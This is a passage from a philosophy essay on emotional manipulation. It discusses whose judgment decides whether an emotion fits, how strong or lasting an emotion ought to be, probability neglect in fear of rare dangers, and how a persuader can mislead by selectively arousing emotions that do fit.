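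We can at least handle Egon's case by asking only whether the emotion fits. Werner often treats a person's "ideal" state as what is good for her, but Noggle's norm is that emotions should be appropriate, and an emotion can be useful without fitting. Suppose Egon tells an employee that her job is at risk so that she will work late. He may think her fear is ideal, but he knows her job is safe, so he doesn't think she has anything to fear. By his own judgment of fit, then, he is manipulating her. The principal is a harder case, because he may really believe that his group's power merits the student's fear.

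Werner puts most weight on the reverse cases. Suppose that the principal is, for once, respectful and encouraging out of professional habit, although he still thinks that it would be good for the student to remain uneducated. Noggle's standard appears to imply that he is manipulating her by being kind. A defender can reply that Noggle requires an intention to lead someone astray, and that a man acting out of habit may not have one. But we can change the case so that the principal takes pity on the student and deliberately makes her proud of an excellent essay, although he thinks that someone like her has no business being proud. Like the lucky Iago, he arouses a fitting emotion that he thinks is unfitting. Yet it is strange to call the principal a manipulator, though natural to call Iago one. Perhaps this is because Iago wants to destroy Othello, in which case our reactions depend partly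 on motives, not just on whose judgment of fit we use.

Noggle's standard should be most helpful to people who are trying not to manipulate others, but Werner argues that it doesn't give them enough guidance. It tells them to use their own ideals *for the other person*. Say Judith knows that Colin cancelled on Ruth because he was tired. Judith would be livid if he did that to her, but she would hardly mind if she also had Ruth's easy-going temperament and values. If she goes by her first reaction, she ignores what Ruth is like, and if she goes by the second, she more or less returns to the target's view. She needs something in between, but Noggle's standard can't tell her what that is without saying what Ruth really ought to feel, which the standard was meant to avoid.

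Werner compares this with a book that claims to be a biography of David Hume but matches the life of Aretha Franklin. At some point we stop taking the biographer's word for whom it is about. In the same way, the principal's beliefs about what is good for his student may really be about his own longing for power. We can't tell whether a belief is about the target without considering whether it is at least a plausible view of her. Werner concludes that a standard based on the persuader's beliefs must also consider whether those beliefs are valid. He seems to be right, but this doesn't establish the objective standard. It only requires persuaders to make a recognisable attempt to work out what the target's situation merits, and people can do that honestly and still get it wrong, as Judith did about the party.

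### Blaming the persuader and protecting the target

Noggle distinguishes *acting manipulatively* from *being manipulated*, and takes the first as the basic notion. One could also keep both notions and use a different standard for each. Judith did not act manipulatively, because her mistake about the party was honest. But Ruth still ended up angry with a friend who had not wronged her, just as she would have if Judith had lied.

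Noggle later moved some way towards this. According to Werner, in 2018 he kept the persuader's view for interpersonal ethics, where the question is whether someone is guilty of acting manipulatively, but suggested that objective criteria might be better for public policy. His example was whether to let healthcare professionals use nudges, which are small changes in how they present a choice. Werner objects that nothing systematic connects the two uses of the word. But they do seem connected, because both standards rely on the norm that emotions should fit. The first depends on whether the persuader was trying to get the target to violate that norm, and the second on whether the persuader's influence did get her to violate it.

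When we are deciding whom to blame, the persuader's beliefs matter most, but so does how he came by them. If Judith heard about the party from a notorious gossip and didn't bother to check, she deserves some blame although she was sincere. Werner makes a similar suggestion about self-serving bias, which is that failing to work against it may be part of what makes a person manipulative. (Some persuaders never form a view about fit at all, which is a further problem.)

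When we are trying to protect people, what the persuader believes matters much less. Suppose a company advertises flood insurance in a town on top of a hill, using footage of a family stranded on a roof. The residents buy cover they don't need, whether the managers are deceiving them or are mistaken about the risk. A regulator deciding whether to pull the advert should ask whether the fear fits the residents' situation. She needs to know what the managers believed only when deciding whether to fine them. The objective standard is also easier to apply when nobody knows what the persuader believes, or when the persuader is software and it is unclear whether it has beliefs.

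The residents' views are still useful to the regulator as evidence. They may know that the lower streets flooded in 1987, or that half the town keeps its valuables in the cellar. But in the end she has to rely on her own judgment of how afraid they should be, and she can be as wrong about that as the managers. If she pulls an advert about a real danger, some people will go without insurance they need.

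## How strong may an aroused emotion be before it stops fitting?

Owen forgets his sister Kate's birthday and remembers three days later. Guilt is the right kind of emotion, because he let her down. But he lies awake for a week and cancels his holiday to apologise in person, although Kate was only a little hurt and would have been happy with a phone call. Their mother, who thinks Owen neglects the family, has been telling him every evening how Kate kept checking her phone that day. Kate did keep checking it, and we would find nothing wrong with their mother's appeal if we asked only whether Owen has something to feel guilty about.

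We therefore have to ask about strength separately, and an emotion can be too weak as well as too strong. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, gives the examples of Josephine, who is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, and Mike, who strongly admires someone who is only a little admirable. People often criticize the strength of an emotion, for instance by telling a friend that what she did at the party wasn't *that* embarrassing. It is harder to say exactly what they are calling too strong.

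### What "strength" measures

Owen's guilt could be strong in several ways. Most obviously, it could feel intense, but it could also keep his mind off everything else, drive him to do something about it, or last a long time. These often go together, but they don't have to. He might wince with guilt and then never think of the birthday again, or feel very little and still spend all of Saturday looking for the perfect present.

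Mason uses "strength" as a technical term for whichever aspects of an emotion bear on whether it is proportionate, and doesn't assume that every aspect does. For example, a pounding heart is part of what makes fear feel intense, but it isn't obvious that a heart can beat faster than the danger merits.

Mason is most interested in urgency. The psychologist Nico Frijda used the term "control precedence" for the way emotions take priority over whatever else we are doing. If a large dog bounds towards a woman absorbed in a book, fear readies her body to run and fixes her attention on the dog. She forgets the book, which is unlikely to draw her attention back.

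An emotion may not fit even if it represents its object accurately, because it can be too urgent or not urgent enough. Tony's fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but he can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. Beatrice's guilt correctly represents what she did as a very grave offence, but she feels hardly any urge to make amends. Both emotions are accurate, but neither seems to fit.

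A defender of accuracy could say that Tony's fear is only the representation, which is fitting, and that his desperation is an unfitting effect of it. Mason replies with the case of Sophie, who makes a minor faux pas, can't stop thinking about it and says she can never show her face there again. If we tell her that it wasn't that embarrassing, we are partly criticising her brooding and her wish to hide, so we seem to treat them as part of her embarrassment.

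D'Arms has suggested another defence. How dangerous a fear represents something as being may depend partly on how strongly the fear grips and motivates us. If so, Tony's fear isn't accurate after all. Mason objects with the case of someone who remembers a minor offence ten years later. Her resentment is much milder, but it may still present the offence as exactly as serious as it did at the time. D'Arms could answer that only her *belief* about the offence has stayed the same. Mason says it needn't seem to the person that her later resentment presents the offence as less serious. This is some evidence against D'Arms's suggestion, though people aren't always good at telling their emotions from their beliefs.

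Getting the urgency right isn't enough either. Suppose Daniel resents James for lying to him, and is just as preoccupied and as keen to hold James to account as the lie merits, but his resentment depicts the lie as far worse than it was. Mason thinks this resentment is disproportionate too, and so defends a hybrid account. An emotion fits if it represents its object accurately and if the balance of reasons also supports its motivating side. These have to be reasons that bear on the object, so a demon's threats don't count. Suppose you break an important promise in order to do a small amount of good. The promise counts in favour of guilt and the good counts against it. How far the promise outweighs the good determines how serious your offence was, and so how strong your guilt should be. (Indignation at a villain in a novel needn't move you to do anything, and for Mason this is no defect.)

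The hybrid account matters for emotional appeals because a persuader can describe a situation accurately and still arouse too much urgency about it. Suppose a fundraiser correctly explains that a church roof will need replacing within ten years, and puts a countdown clock next to the donation button, clearly labeled as showing when the campaign ends. Donors may understand the state of the roof and still feel that they have to give before midnight. To call their urgency unfitting on the accuracy view, we would have to show that the clock makes them misjudge the roof, whereas on the hybrid account we can say that the roof doesn't merit that much hurry.

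### What Smith has to estimate

Noggle's case of Smith, who makes Jones very angry, depends on three estimates. Suppose Jones's landlord has kept the deposit for no good reason, and Smith wants Jones to join a protest. The numbers below for these estimates are invented and represent what Smith believes, on a scale from 0 (no anger) to 10 (rage).

| Case | Anger that fits | Jones's anger now | Jones's anger after the appeal |
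|---|---|---|---|
| Jones has shrugged it off | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Jones is already angry enough | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Smith calms Jones down | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Smith overshoots | 6 | 3 | 8 |

If Jones has shrugged off his landlord's behaviour, Smith does him no wrong by making him angrier. Like the speaker who describes the famine in Rwanda, Smith is moving a weak emotion closer to what the situation merits. If Jones is already angry enough, the same speech would be manipulative, because Smith would be adding anger that he thinks Jones shouldn't feel. Calming Jones down, as a charming letting agent might, would also be manipulative. This is easy to overlook because we tend to think of emotional manipulation as stirring people up.

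The overshoot is awkward for Noggle's account, on which a manipulator must be trying to move someone further from the ideal. Jones's anger starts at 3 and ends at 8, when the ideal is 6. He ends up closer to the ideal, yet Smith is deliberately making him angrier than Smith thinks is right. One could reply that Smith should have stopped at 6, since any further increase moves Jones away from the ideal. This seems right if Smith was able to stop there. If his only option is a video that would raise Jones's anger to 8, and not showing it would leave Jones at 3, showing it is easier to defend.

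A video also reaches people who start with different levels of anger. If it adds three points to everyone's anger, it will bring indifferent tenants closer to a fitting level and push those who were already furious well past it. Smith could know this and still be unable to make a video that suits them all.

How much anger is fitting is hard to estimate when someone isn't sure what happened. Fritz (2022), in *Encroachment on Emotion*, asks whether anger is warranted if Robin's evidence justifies 80% confidence that her cousin has wronged her. Facts that make the wrong more or less probable don't seem to settle this, because we also need to know how probable it must be to warrant anger. Fritz explores the idea that the practical stakes for Robin help set that threshold.

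Scaling anger down by the probability of guilt, instead of setting a threshold, gives a level that fits neither possibility. If the landlord is 80% likely to be guilty and anger of 6 would fit his guilt, scaling would put Jones at 4.8. But 6 fits if the landlord is guilty, and no anger fits if he is innocent. Fritz also discusses an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which either Jake or Barbara has stolen a phone and you suspect Jake only because men steal more often. Buchak thinks that resenting Jake would be unjustified even if the odds against him were high, and resenting him a little hardly seems better. Fear may be different, since it concerns what might happen.

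### Should anger and grief fade?

Suppose Smith judges everything correctly and Jones's anger reaches 6. How long should it stay there? The landlord will always have kept the deposit.

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with grief. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) describes how his mother died suddenly at 55, and how within a few weeks he was living more or less as before, although he still loved her. He asks why it was all right to grieve less when his reason to grieve, that she had died, hadn't changed. His children and job made it important for him to recover, but they didn't give him less to grieve about. He also considers Martha Nussbaum's suggestions that people adjust to the shock of a death, and that the dead gradually become less central to their lives. He accepts both, but his grief faded much faster than his love did. He concludes that the puzzle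 eludes a solution, and thinks it arises for anger and guilt as well.

D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size, which are roughly its kind and its strength. In *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, Na'aman adds length. It may be fitting to regret spilt milk for a moment, but not all day. He argues that some emotions become less fitting the longer they last, even when the reason for them hasn't changed. If you have resented a wrong for years, it is still the reason for your resentment, but it now supports a milder resentment because you have already resented it for so long. In another of his examples, someone learns of a friend's death from a letter that arrives long afterwards. Her grief may fittingly fade later than that of people who knew at the time, so what matters seems to be how long she has grieved, not how long ago the friend died.

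Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, thinks emotions often fade even though their original strength still fits. Emotions have to reset so that they can respond to new events. If someone stayed furious with her parents from the age of ten, her anger couldn't alert her to anything new they did. This explains why anger fades, but it doesn't show that the original offence now merits less anger. Moller says we suffer from a kind of emotional blindness, though he adds that we are free to move on for practical reasons. He can also explain the late letter, since the friend's grief started later and has had less time to reset, so that case doesn't settle the dispute.

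The dispute affects how we should judge repeated appeals. Suppose a tenants' group sends a leaflet about the stolen deposits every month for five years. If Moller is right, each leaflet may bring Jones's anger back towards what the landlord's behaviour merits. If Na'aman is right, Jones has used up some of his reason to be angry, while a tenant who has just heard about the deposits has not, so the same leaflet could encourage too much anger in Jones but not in the new tenant. The leaflets could also keep Jones's anger at 4 for years. Each would pass a test based only on how angry he was that day, but his anger might still last too long.

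Peet and Pitcovski, in *Emotion, Attention, and Reason*, have a different explanation of why it is all right to stop feeling an emotion. On their view, a reason for an emotion can demand a response only while you have it in mind, and practical and moral considerations help determine what you should have in mind. If a friend once borrowed a lot of money from you and never paid it back, you aren't making a mistake when you rarely think about the debt and have a good time with him. But if he mentions that he has just bought something large and frivolous, and this reminds you of the debt and makes you angry, your anger is warranted because it rests on a good reason that you now have in mind.

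Now suppose that someone who wants to break up the friendship mentions the debt every time you are about to see your friend. Your anger may be warranted each time and never too strong. You could still object that this person keeps drawing your attention back to the debt, but a test of proportion won't detect that.

He would have a weaker case if your friend had since paid you back and apologised. According to Na'aman, Pamela Hieronymi thinks resentment is a protest against a threat that a past wrong still poses, and that an apology can remove the threat. Agnes Callard thinks a wrong gives you a reason to be angry forever, but that you may rationally stop caring about it once the wrongdoer has acknowledged it and the relationship is restored. On either view, a reminder that leaves out the apology omits something relevant to how angry you should be now.

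### Proportion without a unit

Real anger doesn't come in points the way it does on the invented scale. One reason is that strength has several aspects and nobody knows how to trade them off, for example how many sleepless nights are equivalent to a cancelled holiday. We also can't tell whether Smith's 6 is the same as Jones's 6. And most of the things that merit emotions, such as betrayals or insults, have no unit.

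Even when a harm can be counted, as deaths can, the count does little to show how strong an emotion should be. Moller points out that we don't feel a thousand times worse when we hear that 10,000 people have died than when we hear that 10 have, and compares this to a camera that can't capture both pure black and the brightness of the sun. If sadness had to be proportional to the number of deaths, either 10 deaths would merit almost no sadness or 10,000 would merit more than anyone can feel. In the second case, a proportionality test would never rule out an appeal about a famine for making people too sad.

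It is more reasonable to ask that emotions be in the right order, so that worse things don't get weaker responses. Mason also allows that there may often be a range of proportional strengths instead of a single correct one. This is vague, but it still excludes clear excess. If Owen feels guiltier about the birthday than about lying to Kate about their father's will, we can see without a unit of measurement that something is wrong, though we can't tell from this alone whether he feels too much guilt about the birthday or too little about the lie.

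We can also judge whether an emotion is too strong by what it urges someone to do. A cancelled holiday is plainly more than Owen owes Kate for a forgotten birthday. This check is particularly useful for emotional appeals, because persuaders usually want people to act and must arouse enough emotion to get them to do so. In Cleon's case, we can doubt that anger strong enough to motivate a massacre was fitting without knowing how much anger would have been.

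Neither check will settle whether Colin's cancelling dinner merits irritation or something a little stronger. It would take surveys to find out whether most people judge outrage by its proportion or just dislike it when it is strong. If a range of strengths is fitting, one friend could try to make Ruth slightly angrier and another could try to calm her down a little, without either of them manipulating her.

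## Does fear follow the size of a risk, and must an honest appeal make it do so?

Unlike other emotions, fear might seem to have a unit for measuring how much of it is fitting, because we can often put numbers on how bad a danger is and how likely it is. Suppose Nadia takes the metro to work in a city where bombers kill about one passenger in a million each year. A candidate for mayor sends her a video of a real attack, with passengers screaming in the smoke and the caption "This could happen to you tomorrow." The footage is genuine and the caption is true. Nadia stops taking the metro, and her heart pounds whenever she walks past a station.

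Her fear seems much too strong for such an unlikely danger. To decide whether the candidate has manipulated her, we need to know how people become so frightened of unlikely things, and how much their fear ought to depend on the odds.

### Judging risks by feeling

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues think that people often judge how risky something is by how good or bad they feel about it, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. People seem to judge benefits by the same feeling, because they tend to rate risky things as not very useful, although a dangerous technology would be unlikely to stay in use if it helped nobody. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, found that this inverse relationship grew stronger when people had less time to judge. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic and colleagues, 2009) describes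 another test, in which information meant to make people like or dislike something, such as nuclear power or food preservatives, changed their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) explains that hearing about a thing's benefits makes people feel better about it, and they then judge it less risky.

A persuader can reduce fear without mentioning the danger. Suppose a company wants to store gas beside a village, and it talks about jobs until the villagers worry less about an explosion. The jobs may be a good reason to accept the risk, but they don't make an explosion less likely. If the villagers' fear was fitting before, it is now too weak.

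*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and think too little about how likely it is. For example, people will pay more for flight insurance that covers only terrorism than for flight insurance that covers all causes, including terrorism.

Probability neglect differs from getting the odds wrong. After watching the video, Nadia might believe that bombers kill one passenger in a thousand, because an attack now comes to mind so easily. Or she might know that the figure is one in a million and be terrified anyway, which is probability neglect. Telling her the odds could correct the first mistake but not the second. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which mistake someone is making.

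### What people would pay to avoid a shock

The best-known evidence for probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Some participants imagined taking part in an experiment with a certain chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. Some of them read that the chance was 1%, others that it was 99% or 100%, and all of them said how much they would pay to get out of the experiment. Sunstein gives these median prices:

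| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If escaping an almost certain shock is worth $10, escaping a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but the median price was $7. People also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but by much less, since avoiding that risk is worth about 20 cents. However, different people priced the 1% and 99% chances, and someone who sees only "1%" has nothing to compare it with. The shocks were also imaginary.

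In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, but only 35% did when they were certain to get it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at 1% and 51% when it was certain. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists this as the paper's only replication and marks it as failed. Nobody in *Many Labs 2* put a price on avoiding a shock, so it didn't test that result, but the failed replication is a reason to trust the shock result less.

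Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average amount they would pay by 173% when he described the cancer plainly, but by only 81% when he described it gruesomely. Probability neglect would predict this result, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rottenstreich and Hsee offered their results as an amendment to prospect theory, the theory that people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. They thought people do this more when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, questions whether the pattern has much to do with risk, because he also found it when people valued payments that involved no chance, such as 10% of $25 for certain. If he is right, people may overrate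 small chances partly because they find the arithmetic confusing. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the paper, argue that his result comes from the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replies that the pattern also appears in the other 25% if one uses the mean instead of the median. The dispute is about money, but it could matter to Nadia, because if "one in a million" confuses her, a clearer way of putting it might calm her down.

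We know even less about dangers as unlikely as hers. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) extends a standard formula to a chance of one in a million and gets a weight of 0.002, which would mean treating the chance as if it were about 2,000 times larger. This is an extrapolation, because according to the paper nobody has measured such weights for chances below 1%.

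These experiments also measure what people would pay, whereas fit concerns what they feel. Feelings may respond to probability even less than payments do. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a painful shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting it made no difference. In another experiment, the odds affected how much people would pay for risky investments but had little effect on how much they worried about them. This suggests that Nadia could make sensible decisions about the metro and still be much too afraid of it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that theories of risky choice should give feelings a larger role, alongside people's calculations about outcomes and odds.

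### Severity, probability or their product

Even if people's fear ignores the odds, we still have to ask whether it should. How much fear is fitting might depend on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, or the two multiplied together. We can compare two risks that Nadia runs every year.

The first is the one-in-a-million chance of dying in a bombing. If dying would shorten her life by 40 years, or 14,600 days, her average loss is 0.0146 days, about 21 minutes. The second is card fraud. Suppose thieves steal the card details of one resident in five each year, and the bank refunds the money, but each victim spends 105 minutes on the phone sorting it out. Her average loss is again 21 minutes.

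If only severity matters, the bombing merits as much fear at one in a million as it would if Nadia knew there was a bomb under her seat. She should also be terrified of every staircase, since a fall could kill her. If only probability matters, card fraud merits 200,000 times as much fear as the bombing. If the product of severity and probability matters, the two merit the same fear.

The product view at least implies that Nadia is much too afraid of the metro. But it seems wrong about card fraud, because an hour or two on the phone merits irritation rather than fear, even when it is certain. So severity seems to help determine whether fear is the right kind of emotion, as well as how strong it should be. Probability may do the same. If Nadia knows for certain that she will lose her job on Friday, sadness or anger may be more fitting than fear, though on the product view her fear should be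 at its strongest.

The average is also a strange thing for one person to be afraid of. Nadia will never lose 21 minutes to a bomber. In any given year she will almost certainly lose nothing, and otherwise she will lose everything. The average makes more sense for a transport ministry, which is responsible for millions of passengers. Sunstein makes a related point, that an individual may do best to ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but that regulators should take it seriously if 200 million people face it. (About 400 of them would come to harm.)

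I doubt that any formula gives the right amount of fear. People can agree on the odds and the harm of children heading soccer balls and still dispute how dangerous it is. But a worse harm merits more fear at the same odds, and the same harm merits much less fear when it is much less likely. So we can criticise a fear that is nearly as strong when the chance of harm is 1% as when it is 99%.

### A true video of a rare attack

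The candidate's video arouses the right kind of emotion, because bombings are dangerous, but the fear is too strong. So the candidate manipulates Nadia by the objective standard, and by Noggle's too if the candidate knows how small the danger is. The caption is true, but that doesn't make the appeal legitimate by either standard, because almost any disaster could happen to you tomorrow. In this case the chance is about one in 365 million.

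The same footage might be honest in another setting. If ten million people use the metro, bombers kill about ten of them a year. Suppose a councillor arguing for more station staff shows the film to colleagues who have never thought about those deaths. They are deciding for the whole city, so some fear on its behalf may fit, although none of them has much reason to fear for their own commute. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, points out that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases in which things went wrong, though he also warns against pointless precautions. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think overreaction is especially likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk, as a candidate for mayor can.

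Stating the odds may not correct Nadia's fear if she is neglecting probability, and it may even backfire. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more concerned about it, even when they mostly heard credible reassurances. If the candidate prints "one in a million" under the smoke and knows that viewers will be just as frightened, she is still trying to arouse too much fear.

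She also has to decide which odds to state. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, and the chance of dying on one of them is about one in a hundred. The odds should cover the period the person is deciding about. If Nadia is thinking of giving up the metro for the rest of a 40-year career, the relevant figure is about one in 25,000.

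Another way is to match the images to the odds. This is hard to do on film, because a video that gave one second to each of a million passengers, including the one who dies, would last eleven and a half days. The candidate could instead show an ordinary rush hour before the attack, or compare the danger with familiar ones. Sunstein reports experiments that compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes much less outrage. When the risk was identical, people still felt much more threatened by the waste. Outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and comparisons with normal levels of risk only reduced this to nearly 2,000-fold. The researchers thought larger reductions were possible if a trusted, neutral source gave people enough help with the numbers. A candidate for mayor is not neutral, and many voters won't trust her, so she may have to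 leave the smoke out of the video.

It is also possible to calm people without discussing the odds. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush encouraged Americans to fly by presenting it as patriotic, and didn't emphasise how unlikely another attack was. If their fear was excessive, he may have moved it closer to what the danger merited. But patriotism has no bearing on whether a plane is safe, so he would have calmed people just as well if the danger had been serious. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), also by Sunstein, recommends that governments reduce even unjustified fear when doing so does more good than harm, because fear is itself harmful. The same reason would sometimes support reducing fear that fits the danger.

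### Dread, lack of control and catastrophe

Some writers would defend Nadia by arguing that ordinary people have a "rival rationality". Experts mostly count deaths, but ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable, fairly distributed or especially dreadful. Nadia can't control what a bomber does, and a bomb kills many people at once in a horrible way.

Sunstein agrees that people care about such things, but thinks probability neglect explains much of why they fear terrorism or shark attacks more than experts do. He doesn't measure how much, so it matters which of these features bear on fear. A horrible death is worse than a quiet one, and a bombing that kills fifty neighbours may damage a community more than fifty separate accidents would. These are good reasons to count a danger as more severe than you would judge from the number of deaths alone. A risk imposed on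 you without your consent, however, is mainly a reason for anger. Villagers may be right to be furious with a company that buries nuclear waste nearby, but their fury doesn't make the waste more dangerous, though if the company tried to hide it, that may be evidence that the danger is greater than it admits. Lack of control is a harder case. It often makes harm more likely, but the odds may already reflect that. If helplessness is bad in itself, it may merit some extra distress even when the odds are low.

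None of this makes it fitting to ignore the odds. A shock is just as painful whether the chance of getting it is 1% or 99%. If people will pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock because they dread the pain, that dread can't explain why they will still pay $7 when the shock is very unlikely. Perhaps they are paying to avoid worrying while they wait. Sunstein mentions people who refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane. Their choice can be sensible, but it doesn't show that the anxiety is fitting.

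A better defence of strong fear is that sometimes nobody knows the odds. Nadia's figure of one in a million comes from past attacks, and bombers can change their plans. In the weeks after September 11, nobody could reliably estimate the chance of another attack. Sunstein himself allows that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. If the candidate showed Nadia the video at a time like that and said the odds were unknown, the candidate might well be arousing a fear that suited the evidence. It would be different if the candidate knew the police had already caught the bombers.

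## Can a persuader mislead by choosing which fitting emotions to arouse?

Helen has until the end of the month to decide whether her father should take a room in a care home. He is 84, lives alone, and fell twice last winter. She visits him every morning and evening, and hasn't slept through the night since the second fall. But he loves his house, and when her mother died, Helen promised him he would never have to leave it. Her brother Simon wants him to stay there. He rings Helen every evening and talks about the promise, the apple trees their father planted, and how their father cried when his sister went into a home. Everything he says is true, and Helen feels guilty whenever she looks at the care home's form.

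Her guilt seems to fit, and we can suppose it is no stronger than breaking such a promise would merit. But other emotions fit too.

| Emotion | What makes it fit | What it draws Helen's attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | She would be breaking her promise | How much her father wants to stay |
| Worry | He falls, and is alone for most of the day | The stairs, and the hours between her visits |
| Love | He is her father | What his days would be like in either place |
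| Relief | She could sleep, and see more of her children | What looking after him costs her |

After two weeks of phone calls, Helen thinks about little except the promise. She would mention the falls if anyone asked, but she no longer thinks of them when she looks at the form, and she tears it up. Simon has told her nothing false, and the one emotion he aroused was of the right kind and strength, but she has decided with a one-sided view of the choice.

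On Peet and Pitcovski's view, the test doesn't catch this by counting Helen's worry as too weak, because a reason demands an emotion only while you have it in mind. Helen therefore makes no mistake by not worrying about falls she isn't thinking of. If anything has gone wrong, it is in what she is thinking about. Even if her worry is too weak, we would have to check the emotions Simon left alone, not the one he aroused, to find that out.

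### How an emotion directs attention

Noggle explains how emotions affect what people think about by quoting Ronald de Sousa, who called emotions "species of determinate patterns of salience" in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). Salience is how strongly something stands out to a person. On de Sousa's view, an emotion limits the information a person takes into account, the inferences she draws from it, and the options she chooses among. He compares this to setting a committee's agenda, where the choice of questions strongly influences the answers.

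Guilt could affect Helen in all these ways. She rereads her father's old letters about the garden, but doesn't ask the home how many staff it has at night. When he tells her he is fine, she assumes he is happy where he is, though he might be hiding another fall. She also sees only two options, keeping her promise or breaking it, so she never considers a night carer or a month's trial stay. Attention probably affects guilt too. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, an experimental paper, concludes that attention helps produce sympathy. If guilt is similar, Simon arouses it by getting Helen to think about the apple trees, and the guilt then keeps her thinking about them.

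Noggle's norm is that emotions should make things stand out only as far as they are relevant. He illustrates it with a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who are deciding where to have dinner. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They agree that taking turns is fair, and last time they went where Hansel wanted. He sulks anyway. Gretel already knows what he would like, so he needn't change any of her beliefs. He plays on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than her own, even though hers should count for more that evening.

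Simon's case is different, because Hansel's preference deserves little weight that evening, whereas Helen's promise deserves a lot. The problem with Simon's calls is that they make other considerations stand out too little. Noggle's norm can cover this, since it applies to things that stand out too little as well as too much. He also thinks that deliberately leaving out a relevant fact is manipulative. His example is a charity that really does collect for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the money goes on overheads such as large salaries. He doesn't state an equivalent rule for emotions, but it would be natural to add that a persuader shouldn't use one fitting emotion to crowd out another that bears on the same choice.

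Noggle notes in a footnote that emotions help make things relevant to us as well as drawing our attention to what is relevant, because what we care about depends largely on our emotions. If Simon's calls made Helen care more about keeping promises and less about sleep, the promise might really become more relevant to her. That is unlikely to happen in a fortnight. She cared about her father's safety before Simon rang and still does, so we can say that the falls stand out less to her than her own concerns warrant. This would be harder to say if he had been ringing for ten years.

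### Complete, balanced or relevant?

To judge Simon's calls, we need a norm for a whole set of emotions. The norm can't reasonably require a persuader who arouses one fitting emotion to arouse all the others, because nobody could do this. Helen's situation also merits grief for her mother, irritation with the council, gratitude to a neighbour and a little nostalgia about the wallpaper. If Simon tried to arouse all of these, Helen would have trouble thinking about either the promise or the falls.

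Balance is a more modest requirement. Simon would have to spend as long on the reasons for moving their father as on the reasons against. But it isn't clear how to sort emotions into sides, since love might lead Helen to keep her father at home or to move him somewhere safer. Equal time can also mislead. If their father were falling every week and his doctor thought the next fall might kill him, ten minutes on the apple trees and ten on the stairs would make the choice look much closer than it is.

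Relevance seems the best of the three. On this standard, a person's emotions should together make things stand out roughly in proportion to how much they bear on her choice. Simon can then leave out the wallpaper and spend more time on whatever matters more. But anyone who knows how much everything bears on the choice is already close to knowing what to choose. If Simon sincerely thinks that a promise to a parent outweighs almost anything, then on Noggle's persuader-relative standard he is at worst giving Helen bad advice, not manipulating her.

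Even without exact weights, we can ask whether Simon thinks Helen would decide differently if the falls were as vivid to her as the promise. If he does, and steers the conversation away from them for that reason, he is relying on her not seeing the choice clearly. If he would happily talk about the falls, because he thinks she would still make the same decision, his choice of topic is much less troubling.

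Simon might say that he has to start somewhere, but he doesn't have to start in the same place every evening. Some defenders of nudges make a similar argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Because a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, they see nothing manipulative in choosing the order deliberately. The entry's counterexample is a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The counterexample doesn't show that all deliberate selection is wrong, however, since the surgeon could choose the order that gives the patient the clearer idea of the risk.

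### Advocates and friends

Many people choose which emotions to arouse as part of their job. A defence lawyer tries to arouse sympathy for her client and leaves the prosecutor to arouse indignation on behalf of the victim. We accept this because the jurors hear both lawyers and know that each is partial. The trial as a whole ought to give them a proportionate view. If Helen also had a sister who rang every evening about the falls, Simon's calls would do little harm. But Simon is arguing for one side with nobody arguing for the other, and Helen may think he is just helping her to decide.

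A good friend often chooses which emotions to arouse in order to correct someone else's one-sided influence. Suppose an old friend of Helen's hears about Simon's calls and talks only about how tired she looks, and how pleasant it would be to visit her father without having to do his washing. The friend is as one-sided as Simon, but Helen has felt little except guilt for a fortnight, so the conversation gives her a more balanced view. If she had already been impatient to be rid of her father, the same remarks would have made her view less balanced. We can't tell whether an appeal will leave someone with a lopsided view without knowing what they already have in mind, just as we couldn't judge Smith without knowing how angry Jones was.

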